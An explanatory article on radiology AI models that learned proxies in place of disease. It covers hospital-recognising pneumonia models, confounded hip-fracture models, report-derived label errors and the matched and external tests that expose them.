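# Radiology AI that learned the wrong signal: documented cases, their causes and the tests that expose them

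## How an imaging algorithm ends up using a proxy

Radiology AI is software that analyses medical images such as X-rays and CT scans. A typical program takes a chest X-ray and estimates the probability, as a number between 0 and 1, that the patient has each of several diseases. Most such programs are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers tune these parameters on many thousands of old images for which they already have the answers. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) reported a model that outperformed three radiologists at spotting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs on a test of 500 X-ray studies.

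A good score doesn't show what the network used to get it. Some networks have scored well by detecting which hospital took the X-ray, or whether a chest drain was already in place. Others accurately reproduce the answers in their training data, but those answers are a poor substitute for what a doctor needs. The clinical target is what an algorithm should detect or predict, such as an untreated collapsed lung. A proxy is anything used in place of the target, either as a cue in the image or as the label or score that developers optimise.

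Researchers have closely documented the problem in seven groups of models: pneumonia models that recognised the hospital, hip-fracture models that drew on scanner and patient details, collapsed-lung models that detected the chest drain, COVID-19 models that told datasets apart, knee X-ray models that predicted diet and pain, chest X-ray models with access to hidden traces of race, sex and age, and language models that answer questions about scans without using the scan. Most of these are research models, and a fault in one is not evidence that a particular product in clinical use has the same fault.

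### From archive to test score

The images come from hospital archives. Two public collections of chest X-rays appear often in this field. ChestX-ray14 has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and CheXpert has 224,316 images of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital. The hospitals took these X-rays to treat people, so the images also contain traces of hospital routine, such as the make of the scanner, a pacemaker, or the metal token that a technician places in the corner to mark left and right.

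Every image then needs a label, the answer that the network should give. Paying radiologists to reread a hundred thousand X-rays is expensive. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), who introduced the first version of the NIH collection in *ChestX-ray8*, also ruled out the online crowd workers who label ordinary photographs, because they have no medical training. Both teams instead used software to extract labels from the written report that a radiologist had filed with each image.

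The Stanford software labels each report from its closing summary. It finds phrases that mention any of 14 observations, uses grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the mentions of each observation into one label. In one sample report, "old right rib fractures" became a positive label for fracture, and "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" became two negative labels. A pattern that might reflect "an atypical infection" became an uncertain label for pneumonia. Observations with no matching phrase were left blank.

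Training comes next. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, followed the usual recipe. They put 70% of patients into a training set, 10% into a tuning set for decisions made along the way, and 20% into a test set that played no part in training. For each training image the computer compares the network's prediction with the label and works out a penalty, the loss. For a single disease the standard loss is

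L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is the label (1 for disease, 0 for none) and p is the predicted probability. If the label is 1 and the network outputs 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it outputs 0.1, the loss is 2.30. An optimisation procedure then nudges all the parameters (6,963,081 of them in this case) in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set until the results on the tuning set stop improving. Finally the developers score the network on the test set.

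The loss formula depends only on the label and the prediction, with no term for the lungs or for where in the image the evidence lay. If a metal token in the corner lowers the loss as much as a patch of inflamed lung does, training reinforces the use of both equally. Zech and colleagues note that standard networks don't even build in the fact that pneumonia is in the lungs.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the layout so that position no longer matched shape, it did no better than chance, because it had learned to sort by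 position. At least three rules fit the training pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data showed that the researchers meant shape.

### Reading the scores

The most common performance measure in this literature is the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUROC). It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

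A model scores five patients for pneumonia. The two with pneumonia get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three without it get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who has pneumonia with one who doesn't, and the patient with pneumonia scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUC is the share of pairs ranked correctly, with a tie counting as half, so here it is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

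A clinic has to choose a threshold to act on the scores. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags the patients who scored 0.9 and 0.6. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that it flags, is one in two. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients that it doesn't flag, is two in three. Prevalence is the share of images in a dataset that come from diseased patients, here two in five.

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of disease. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten patients with a score of 0.9 are ill. The AUC does not measure calibration. Halving all five scores preserves their ranking, so the AUC stays at 0.83, but the average predicted probability falls from 0.46 to 0.23 in a group where 40% are ill.

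None of these numbers depends on why the model ranked one patient above another.

### The image route: shortcuts

Suppose a hospital X-rays its ward patients on scanner A and its outpatients on scanner B. Pneumonia appears in 50 of 100 images from A and 10 of 100 from B. A program could ignore the lungs and output 0.5 for every image from A and 0.1 for every image from B. It would have an AUC of 0.74 and be perfectly calibrated.

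The scanner here is a confounder, a variable linked to both the image's appearance and the likelihood of disease. The visible trace of the scanner is the shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. Researchers use these terms more loosely. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists "confounders", "spurious correlations" and "Clever Hans behavior" (after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner) as names for the same phenomenon.

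Medical images contain many such cues. *RoentMod*, which describes a tool for altering chest X-rays to expose shortcuts, groups the established ones into markers of the hospital or care setting, patient attributes such as age and sex, and medical devices. Many are easy for a network to extract but invisible to a casual viewer. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) trained a network to tell which of four public collections an X-ray came from. Its overall sensitivity was 98.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Cues to an image's source are therefore available to any model trained on a mixture of these collections, but determining whether a particular disease model uses them requires a separate experiment.

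### The label route: optimising the wrong quantity

A network can also go wrong with no misleading cue in the image, because the label differs from the clinical target. Emphysema is a lung disease, while subcutaneous emphysema is air trapped under the skin. For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) inspected samples of ChestX-ray14 and found that 86% of the images labelled "emphysema" showed air under the skin, because the labelling software had matched the word. The figure is rough, since one reader checked about 50 images per label, but no plausible correction would make the label reliable. A network that reproduced it perfectly would mostly detect air under the skin.

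Better text-matching would not fix every labelling error, because radiologists leave out of their reports what the referring doctor already knows or does not need. Wang and colleagues tested their software on reports from another collection that had been read by humans, since the NIH reports had not, and all of its positive labels for an enlarged heart matched those readings. Oakden-Rayner checked the software's positive labels for the same condition against the images and could confirm 70% on a generous reading and 52% by ordinary clinical standards.

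In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) compared image labels with report labels for 500 CheXpert studies. Five radiologists had labelled the images without the reports, and a radiologist had labelled the reports without the images. Average agreement across eight findings was between 0.31 and 0.43 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, depending on how uncertain labels were counted. In 101 studies, the image readers marked an enlarged heart but the report label was negative. Intensive-care patients have repeated X-rays, and their reports often don't mention an enlarged heart that has not changed. In 49 studies, the report label was positive for fluid in the lungs but the image readers marked none. The reporting radiologist had often seen earlier X-rays and was describing fluid that had "nearly resolved".

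Some of that disagreement is an artefact of the labelling instructions. The report labellers were told to mark only the most specific finding and leave its parent category blank, which probably accounts for many of the 223 mismatches on one broad category. The average therefore makes reports look somewhat worse than they are. Rafferty and colleagues attribute more of the error to the software. Their two radiologists each agreed with only about half of the labels on 120 CheXpert images. At least one of them objected to the labels on 70 images, and the original report supported the objection for 64 of those. The reports and the software probably both introduce errors, in proportions that will differ from one finding to another.

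The best-known example of the label route comes from outside imaging. Health systems in the United States chose patients for extra care using an algorithm that predicted future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were less likely to be chosen than equally sick white patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that unequal access to care meant less money was spent on Black patients. The disparity could have occurred even if the algorithm had predicted costs perfectly. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validation would have passed the algorithm.

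The score that developers use to pick the best model can be a proxy in the same way. A missed pneumonia may delay life-saving treatment, while a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary course of antibiotics. The AUC doesn't account for how harmful each error is, so the model with the highest AUC may not be the best one for patients.

### Why the usual test does not catch it

Held-out test sets are meant to catch overfitting. An overfitted network has learned the quirks of individual training images, including noise that won't recur, so it does badly on new images. Zech and colleagues guarded against this by stopping training once results on the tuning set levelled off. These checks don't catch a shortcut, because the training, tuning and test images all come from the same archive and all contain the scanner's trace.

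Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by where they stop working:

| What the rule relies on | Training images | New images from the same source | Images in which the cue no longer goes with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirks of single images (overfitting) | Works | Fails | Fails |
| A shortcut | Works | Works | Fails |
| The disease itself | Works | Works | Works |

More images from the same hospitals help against overfitting but not against shortcut learning, because the new images contain the shortcut too. Geirhos and colleagues made this point about large datasets in general, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* makes it about medical datasets.

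Researchers distinguish between an internal test, on unseen images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and an external test, on images from other hospitals. One network that Rafferty and colleagues trained on ChestX-ray14 had an average AUC over six labels of 0.921 on the internal test, but 0.723 on a Spanish collection, 0.652 on an intensive-care collection from Boston, and 0.516, which is close to chance, on CheXpert. A drop like this is a warning sign, but it does not prove that the network used a shortcut, since the other hospitals also had different patients and sometimes different labelling software. Zech and colleagues note that scores can even rise on an external test if the training hospital's labels were noisy and the outside ones are clean.

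A good result on external data doesn't show that a model is free of shortcuts either. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that the training data and the external data may contain the same shortcut. Chest drains are the obvious candidate, because hospitals everywhere use them to treat collapsed lungs. A model that detects drains could do well on many archives and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no drain. Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut as a rule that fails to transfer to new conditions is therefore too narrow for medicine. A safer criterion is whether the cue is evidence of the disease.

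Researchers can also use a saliency map, which marks the regions of an image that most influenced a model's output. A bright spot over a token in the corner of the image strongly suggests that the model is using a proxy. A bright spot over the correct organ is less reassuring than it looks. In experiments with photographs of the back of the eye, *Mask of Truth* found that a model could use the correct region but still rely on the wrong feature within it.

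## Pneumonia: the model that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia model trained at one hospital would work at another. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. Their network reproduced CheXNet, a published research model, and no hospital was using it on patients.

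Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai collection, where 34.2% of the images were labelled positive, than in the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%) collections. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which technicians wheel to the beds of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All the Indiana patients were outpatients.

The researchers trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept Indiana for external testing. These are the AUCs for pneumonia:

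| Trained on | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The external AUC was significantly lower than the internal AUC in three of the five comparisons. The AUC fell most for the model trained on both hospitals, from 0.931 to 0.815.

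The 0.931 is odd even without the Indiana results, because the model scored much higher on the two sets together than on either one separately. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images, about the same as the models trained on each hospital alone.

### How far the hospital alone will go

After outside review of their analysis, Zech and colleagues added a baseline that does not use the image. It scores every X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate, so all Mount Sinai images rank above all NIH images. Its AUC on the combined test set was 0.861.

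The result follows from simple counting. Let a be the share of diseased images that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of healthy images that come from there. Now draw one diseased and one healthy image at random. With probability a(1 − b), the diseased image is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, and the baseline ranks them correctly. With probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), both are from the same hospital, which is a tie and counts as half. Otherwise the ranking is wrong. So

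AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b)/2

If the hospitals have the same prevalence, a equals b and the AUC is 0.5.

Zech and colleagues don't list the number of pneumonia cases in each test set, but their other figures imply it. Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the proportions of images with and without pneumonia. For the NIH model on Mount Sinai images, accuracy was 0.476, sensitivity 0.950 and specificity 0.212. If π is the prevalence, then 0.476 = 0.950π + 0.212(1 − π), which gives π ≈ 0.358, or about 3,000 of the 8,388 images. Pneumonia is so rare in the NIH test set that rounding makes this method unreliable there, but the NIH collection's overall rate of 1.2% gives about 265 cases in 22,062 images.

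| Test images | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 3,000 | 5,388 |
| NIH | 265 | 21,797 |
| Total | 3,265 | 27,185 |

Here a is 3,000/3,265, or 0.919, and b is 5,388/27,185, or 0.198. The formula gives 0.860, which matches the reported 0.861 to within rounding. On this test set, only a score above 0.86, rather than 0.5, shows that a model uses anything in the image besides the hospital.

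Combined training mainly improved the ranking of diseased Mount Sinai images against healthy NIH images, and hardly changed ranking within each hospital. By the same counts, these Mount Sinai-against-NIH pairs make up about 74% of all possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy image, and pairs from the same hospital make up about 25%. Zech and colleagues don't break down their results this way, but the AUCs in their table imply that the NIH model ranked about 80% of the Mount Sinai-against-NIH pairs correctly, the Mount Sinai model about 90%, and the combined model at least 97%.

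Some of that success was probably legitimate. The models trained at a single hospital could not have learned that pneumonia is more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, yet they ranked most of these pairs correctly, perhaps because very ill inpatients look different from healthy outpatients. But the extra gain from combining the hospitals' data is what we would expect if the model had learned to tell the hospitals apart.

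The model would have been of little use in a clinic. The researchers set the threshold on each test set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. With these thresholds, the model cleared 71% of the healthy images in the combined set, but only 45% of those from Mount Sinai alone and 23% of those from NIH alone. At Indiana it also cleared 23%, which means about 2,900 false alarms among 3,768 healthy images.

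The models' predicted probabilities were further off than their rankings. The ideal slope on a calibration plot is 1. The NIH model had a slope of 10.4 at Mount Sinai, where its probabilities were far too low, and the Mount Sinai model had a slope of 0.047 at the NIH, where its probabilities were far too high.

### Changing only the prevalence

Mount Sinai and the NIH differ in much more than their pneumonia rates, including the age of their patients, who were 16 years older on average at Mount Sinai. To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split of cases between the hospitals changed from one cohort to the next. They also kept the pneumonia rate equal for men and women. The "hospital alone" column below comes from the formula above, and the other AUCs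 are from their paper.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Internal test | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the model performed equally well on internal and Indiana data. When the rates differed roughly tenfold in either direction, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC was significantly below it. A 99-fold difference widened the gap. The amount of data and the overall prevalence stayed the same, so neither can explain the higher internal scores. This is the best evidence in the study that the models used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

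The fall at Indiana is less certain because Indiana had only 39 positive images. The 95% confidence intervals are therefore wide, at 0.552 to 0.730 for the most lopsided Mount Sinai cohort and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one. Also, 90% or 99% of the pneumonia cases in the lopsided cohorts came from a single hospital, and a narrower range of cases could hurt external performance even without a shortcut.

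Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed this up in *When More is Less*, using four public collections and nine labels. They trained models on images from one hospital, then added images from a second to the training data, and tested on images from both. They divided the test images into four groups (diseased and healthy at each hospital) and recorded the accuracy in the worst group, because an average can hide poor accuracy in one group. Adding the second hospital lowered accuracy in the worst group in 47 of 108 cases, even though the test included images from that hospital.

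In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy rose for images where a guess based on the hospital alone would be right and fell for images where that guess would be wrong. Accuracy should not fall for the second group if a model is making better use of the lungs. Results for pneumonia were particularly bad, with few improvements and many sharp declines. The harm also tended to be greater when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one.

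These results are compatible with the better AUC that Zech and colleagues found when they combined hospitals, because worst-group accuracy depends on the threshold and AUC does not. The typical worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16%, so some of the loss of accuracy may come from models whose scores rarely cross the threshold, in which case a clinic could partly correct it by moving the threshold.

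Compton and colleagues also tried discarding healthy images from the hospital with less disease until the two hospitals' disease rates matched. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had hurt performance, the balanced mixture did better than the unbalanced one 45 times, but better than training on one hospital alone only 33 times.

### How easily a network can name the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images.

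Another network identified the department within Mount Sinai where each X-ray was taken. It correctly classified all 5,805 test images from the inpatient wards and all 449 from the emergency department, all taken on portable scanners. Pneumonia rates also differed between the two, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. A model trained and used at one hospital can therefore still rely on the department when predicting pneumonia.

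The researchers discovered why this was so easy only after the network's perfect score, when they looked through the images themselves. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white instead of black, and these images also carried distinctive text.

Covering the text and markers would not solve the problem. Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into a grid of 49 squares and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty. Compton and colleagues cropped X-rays to the central 8 by 8 pixels, and a network still identified which of four collections they came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

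Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, cropped images from the same four collections to the lungs and blacked out the upper corners. Their best network still identified which collection an image came from with about 99% accuracy. Accuracy was almost as high when they removed everything except the heart and lung tissue, and 89% when they used only outlines of the organs. The collections originally had different file formats and image sizes, and converting them to a common format may not have removed every trace of those differences. A disease model trained on the same files could also use those traces.

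Such tests do not prove that a disease model uses the cue, as *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) showed with brain MRI scans. A simple classifier identified the scanning site from the output of trained networks, scoring about 0.9 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did just as well with untrained networks, whose parameters were random, and scored 0.95 on the raw scans shrunk to 12 by 12 by 12 points. The site information was already in the scans and passed through the networks without their having learned to recognise it.

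The same caution applies to Compton and colleagues' finding that the internal features of their disease models could separate the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from training. An untrained network might have passed the same test. To show that a model uses the site, researchers have to vary how well the site predicts the disease and see whether the model's predictions change, as Zech and colleagues did with their artificial cohorts. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) describes a similar experiment that deliberately confounded site and diagnosis, and its results also suggest that the models used the site.

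### The metal token

People often retell the study as one in which a network found pneumonia by spotting a metal token. Geirhos and colleagues helped spread this version by writing that the model had learned to identify hospitals, for instance from the token, and could predict reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all".

The published heatmap highlights the left-or-right token in the corner of the image, but it came from the network trained to name the hospital, without pneumonia labels. It therefore shows that the token helps to identify the hospital, but leaves open whether the pneumonia model used it.

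The combined model did learn a fair amount about pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai, where recognising the hospital is no help, although cues to the department or scanner may account for some of that performance. At Indiana, where every image came from the same hospital system and every patient was an outpatient, its AUC was 0.815.

In a separate essay, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech published heatmaps for disease predictions by a model trained on NIH images. In one X-ray with an enlarged heart, the heart, the printed word "PORTABLE" and the side marker all raised the predicted probability. In another, the heart raised it but the area around the marker lowered it, apparently because the marker belonged to a regular scanner.

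The pneumonia examples were worse. In one, the patient had visible signs of pneumonia in the lower right lung, and the model gave a probability of 5%, which was higher than for 97.5% of the images in the collection. But the heatmap showed that two of the most suspicious areas of the lung had lowered the probability, while the bottom edges of the image had raised it most.

These are a few selected cases, and the heatmaps are coarse, with only 49 squares per image and some blurring between neighbouring squares. They make it plausible that disease models use scanner markings, but they can't show how often this happens.

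### What the Indiana result can support

Performance fell from 0.931 internally to 0.815 at Indiana. The Indiana test set had only 39 positive images, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. The whole interval is below the internal result, but the model's true performance at Indiana remains uncertain.

The label also had a different meaning at each hospital. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist had explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other two collections used stricter rules. In the study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) checked the Mount Sinai labelling software against 122 hand-labelled reports. The software missed 7 of 41 positive reports and wrongly flagged 7 of 81 negative ones. The human labellers marked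 34% of these reports positive, so software errors can't explain the high rate at Mount Sinai. It is probably due to the looser rule and the sicker patients.

So some of the difference in accuracy between hospitals may come from a difference in what the pneumonia label means. A model trained to predict whether a radiologist might mention pneumonia will lose accuracy when tested against a narrower label, even if it uses no shortcut.

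Combining the hospitals also did no visible harm at Indiana, where the combined model had an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.756 for the Mount Sinai model and 0.725 for the NIH model. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be chance, but nothing in these figures suggests that either single-hospital model was the better choice. A better-supported criticism is that the AUC of 0.931 greatly overstated how well the model could separate sick from healthy patients at any one hospital.

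### A shortcut that could pass an external test

An external test may fail to expose a model's reliance on portable scanners, as with chest drains. The side marker used at Mount Sinai may not exist elsewhere, but doctors everywhere use portable scanners for patients too ill to get out of bed. Zech therefore argues in his essay that a model that rates portable X-rays as more likely to show pneumonia would probably keep its advantage at other hospitals.

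Suppose that at a new hospital, 70% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 30% of those without it come from portable scanners. Ranking by scanner type alone would give an AUC of 0.70, by the same formula as before. But among bedside patients the ranking would be no better than chance, because all their X-rays come from portable scanners. Their doctors already know that these patients are too ill to move, and want to know whether their lungs show pneumonia.

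The Indiana images could not have settled the matter, because the patients were all outpatients and few if any would have needed a bedside scan. The NIH images could not have settled it either, because they carry no record of the scanner type. Researchers can partly test this with datasets that record the direction of the beam, since portable scanners usually send it from front to back, while patients who can stand are normally X-rayed from back to front. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) describes a method for finding the kinds of images a classifier gets wrong. For some findings, front-to-back chest X-rays were harder for the classifier when the patient was healthy and easier when the patient was ill, as one would expect if it treated the view as a sign of disease.

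In the Stanford collection, however, the link between portable scanners and pneumonia is reversed. Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) found in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* that 2.1% of its front-to-back images had a positive pneumonia label, compared with 3.9% of its back-to-front images. A model that learned this pattern would be less accurate at a hospital where the usual link holds.

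Janizek and colleagues tried to stop a model from relying on the X-ray view by training two networks against each other. One predicted pneumonia, and the other predicted the view from the pneumonia score alone. Training penalised the first network whenever the second was right, which pushed the first towards scores that carry no information about the view. The resulting model did better on X-rays from a different hospital system than one trained in the standard way. It also did better than a model trained on data with equal pneumonia rates in both views, for which the researchers had to discard 77,117 images, 35% of their training data.

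This method has its own drawback, because a score that is independent of the view cannot be well calibrated for both bedside patients and others where pneumonia really is more common in the bedside group.

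## Hip fracture: scanner and patient details in place of the break

The pneumonia models could exploit differences between hospitals. Some of the same researchers then studied Mount Sinai alone to find out how many details of a patient's care an algorithm can detect in a hip X-ray, and whether a fracture model relies on them. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients. Software used the radiologists' reports to label 779 of the images (3%) as showing a fracture.

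The researchers also recorded five facts about each patient (sex, age, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 facts about how the hospital delivered care, called hospital process variables. The process variables included the scanner, the department, the technician, and whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority.

The researchers trained one model to predict fracture from the image and another for each of the 19 other variables. All 20 did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for order priority and 0.78 for fracture. Every variable had been reduced to two values, so the AUC of 1.00 is for distinguishing the two most common scanners rather than all 12.

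Fifteen of the 19 variables were statistically associated with fracture across the whole collection, and the other four were associated with it in images from at least one scanner, so the fracture model had many proxies it could use.

### Building a matched test set

In a matched test set, the diseased and healthy cases are alike on possible confounders. Zech and colleagues had varied the training data to see whether their pneumonia models used the hospital. Badgeley and colleagues left the trained model alone and changed only the images they tested it on:

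1. Keep all 207 fracture images from the original test set.
2. Choose the variables to match on, and fill in any missing values.
3. Measure how much each fracture image differs on those variables from each of the 5,763 healthy images.
4. Pair a fracture image with the most similar healthy one, remove that healthy image from the pool, and move on to the next fracture.
5. Check how many of the variables are still linked to fracture, then score the model on the new set.

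For step 3, the researchers used Gower's method, which combines numbers, such as age, and categories, such as scanner, into one distance between two patients. In its basic form, a category scores 0 if the patients share it and 1 if they don't. A number scores the difference between the patients' values divided by the range of that variable in the data. The distance is the average score over all variables.

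For example, a woman of 80 who had a fall and was X-rayed on scanner A could be matched with either of two healthy women who also fell, a 76-year-old X-rayed on scanner B or a 60-year-old X-rayed on scanner A. If ages in the dataset span 80 years, their distances from her on sex, age and falls are (0 + 4/80 + 0)/3 = 0.02 and (0 + 20/80 + 0)/3 = 0.08, so the 76-year-old is the better match. With the scanner included, the distances become 0.26 and 0.06, and the 60-year-old is the better match despite the larger age gap, because matching on more variables can loosen the match on each one.

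The table gives the results. The sensitivities and specificities come from the study's preprint of the same title, by Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018).

| Test set | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 0.78 (0.74–0.81) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Random subsample of healthy images | 0.77 (0.73–0.82) | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) | 0.78 | 0.66 |
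| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 (0.62–0.72) | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Matched on patient and hospital process variables | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) | 0.74 | 0.37 |

The random subsample is a control. It has about as many images as the matched sets but keeps the confounding, and its AUC of 0.77 shows that a smaller test set alone doesn't lower the score.

The fracture images are the same in every row, so the whole decline comes from the healthy ones. At a threshold of 0.033, the model flagged 153 of the 207 fractures in both the full set and the fully matched set. It also flagged 26% of the healthy images in the full set, and 63% in the fully matched set, where the healthy patients' recorded details resembled those of the fracture patients.

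A developer who matched only on age and sex, the details most likely to be on file, would have found almost nothing wrong with the model. The later drop to 0.67 is hard to attribute to patient traits alone, because matching on pain and falls also happened to equalise the odds of fracture between the two most common scanners. Badgeley and colleagues suspect that patients with different symptoms take different routes through the hospital and so are scanned on different machines.

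The final AUC of 0.52 is indistinguishable from chance. Its confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 411 images as independent when they came from only 186 patients. But even an AUC of 0.6 would be poor for a fracture detector.

### What the image added

Badgeley and colleagues also trained models that did not use the X-ray and, as with pneumonia, these could outscore a model that did. Hospital process variables alone gave an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.79 for patient variables and 0.78 for the X-ray. Adding the X-ray to the hospital process variables did not help.

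Patient and hospital variables together gave an AUC of 0.87, slightly less than hospital variables alone, although extra information shouldn't make a well-fitted model worse. Adding the image raised the AUC to 0.91. The image may have filled gaps in the records, since the department was missing for 8,005 X-rays. The image features may also have contained some evidence of fracture that the image-only model did not use. The claim that the image adds nothing therefore depends on which variables are already in the model.

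Some later papers misreport the scanner result. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) lists "scanner identity predicting hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy" among the known shortcuts. The perfect score was for predicting the scanner from the image. Even combined with the other hospital process variables, the scanner predicted fracture with a score of only 0.89.

### The doctor who counts the same fact twice

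Badgeley and colleagues see a problem with an algorithm using these variables when a doctor combines its output with what she already knows about the patient. They don't object if the algorithm works entirely alone.

Suppose 3% of all patients X-rayed have a fracture, but the figure is 10% among elderly patients who have fallen. An image model detects the patient's age and the emergency department's scanner, but not the break itself, and outputs 10%. The doctor already knows the patient's age and history, so her estimate should stay at 10%. If she treats the output as new evidence, she will multiply her odds of fracture by 3.6 (the increase from 3:97 to 10:90), which raises her estimate from 10% to 29%.

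The researchers simulated this doctor with naive Bayes, a method that combines pieces of evidence as if they were independent. They compared it with a single model trained on both the image and the other variables, which could learn how the two overlap.

| Information used | Without the image | Naive Bayes, with the image | Single model, with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient variables | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
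| Patient and hospital process variables | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Naive Bayes did worse than the single model in both cases, but by only 0.01 or 0.02 in AUC, and it did better than ignoring the image. So in this simulation, a doctor who double-counted would still rank patients better with the model than without it. But the error in the worked example is in calibration, which AUC doesn't measure. The doctor might rank her patients correctly and still greatly overestimate each one's chance of a fracture. The study doesn't report how far the combined probabilities were off.

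A different hip-fracture algorithm has helped doctors. In *A Human-Algorithm Integration System for Hip Fracture Detection on Plain Radiography*, 34 physicians read X-rays with and without its help. With it, their median sensitivity rose from 95% to 99% and median specificity from 90% to 95%. This is evidence against general pessimism about such tools, but the study doesn't show whether doctors would benefit from a model that mostly repeats what is in the patient's file.

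Badgeley and colleagues suggest giving the model the patient and hospital variables as explicit inputs and reporting separately how much each contributed. A doctor could then correct for information the model lacks. For example, if the model raised its estimate of a woman's risk because she was past the menopause, her doctor could adjust for hormone replacement therapy.

### A weak detector with little else to use

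Badgeley and colleagues conclude that their model predicted fracture indirectly, through the other variables, instead of detecting the break. The matched tests support this, but the model's design left few other ways for it to predict fracture.

The researchers started with a network that had learned to classify everyday photographs. They shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, and the network converted it into 2,048 numbers. They compressed these into ten principal components, the combinations that vary most from one X-ray to the next. They then fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. Eight of the ten components were more closely related to the scanner than to any other variable. A thin fracture line changes very few pixels and so adds little to the variation between X-rays. The compression may have discarded it before the model was given any fracture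 labels.

The labels were also poor. A fracture anywhere in the image counted as a positive, even outside the hip. Radiologists often had several views of the same patient, so a fracture they reported might not be visible in every image labeled positive.

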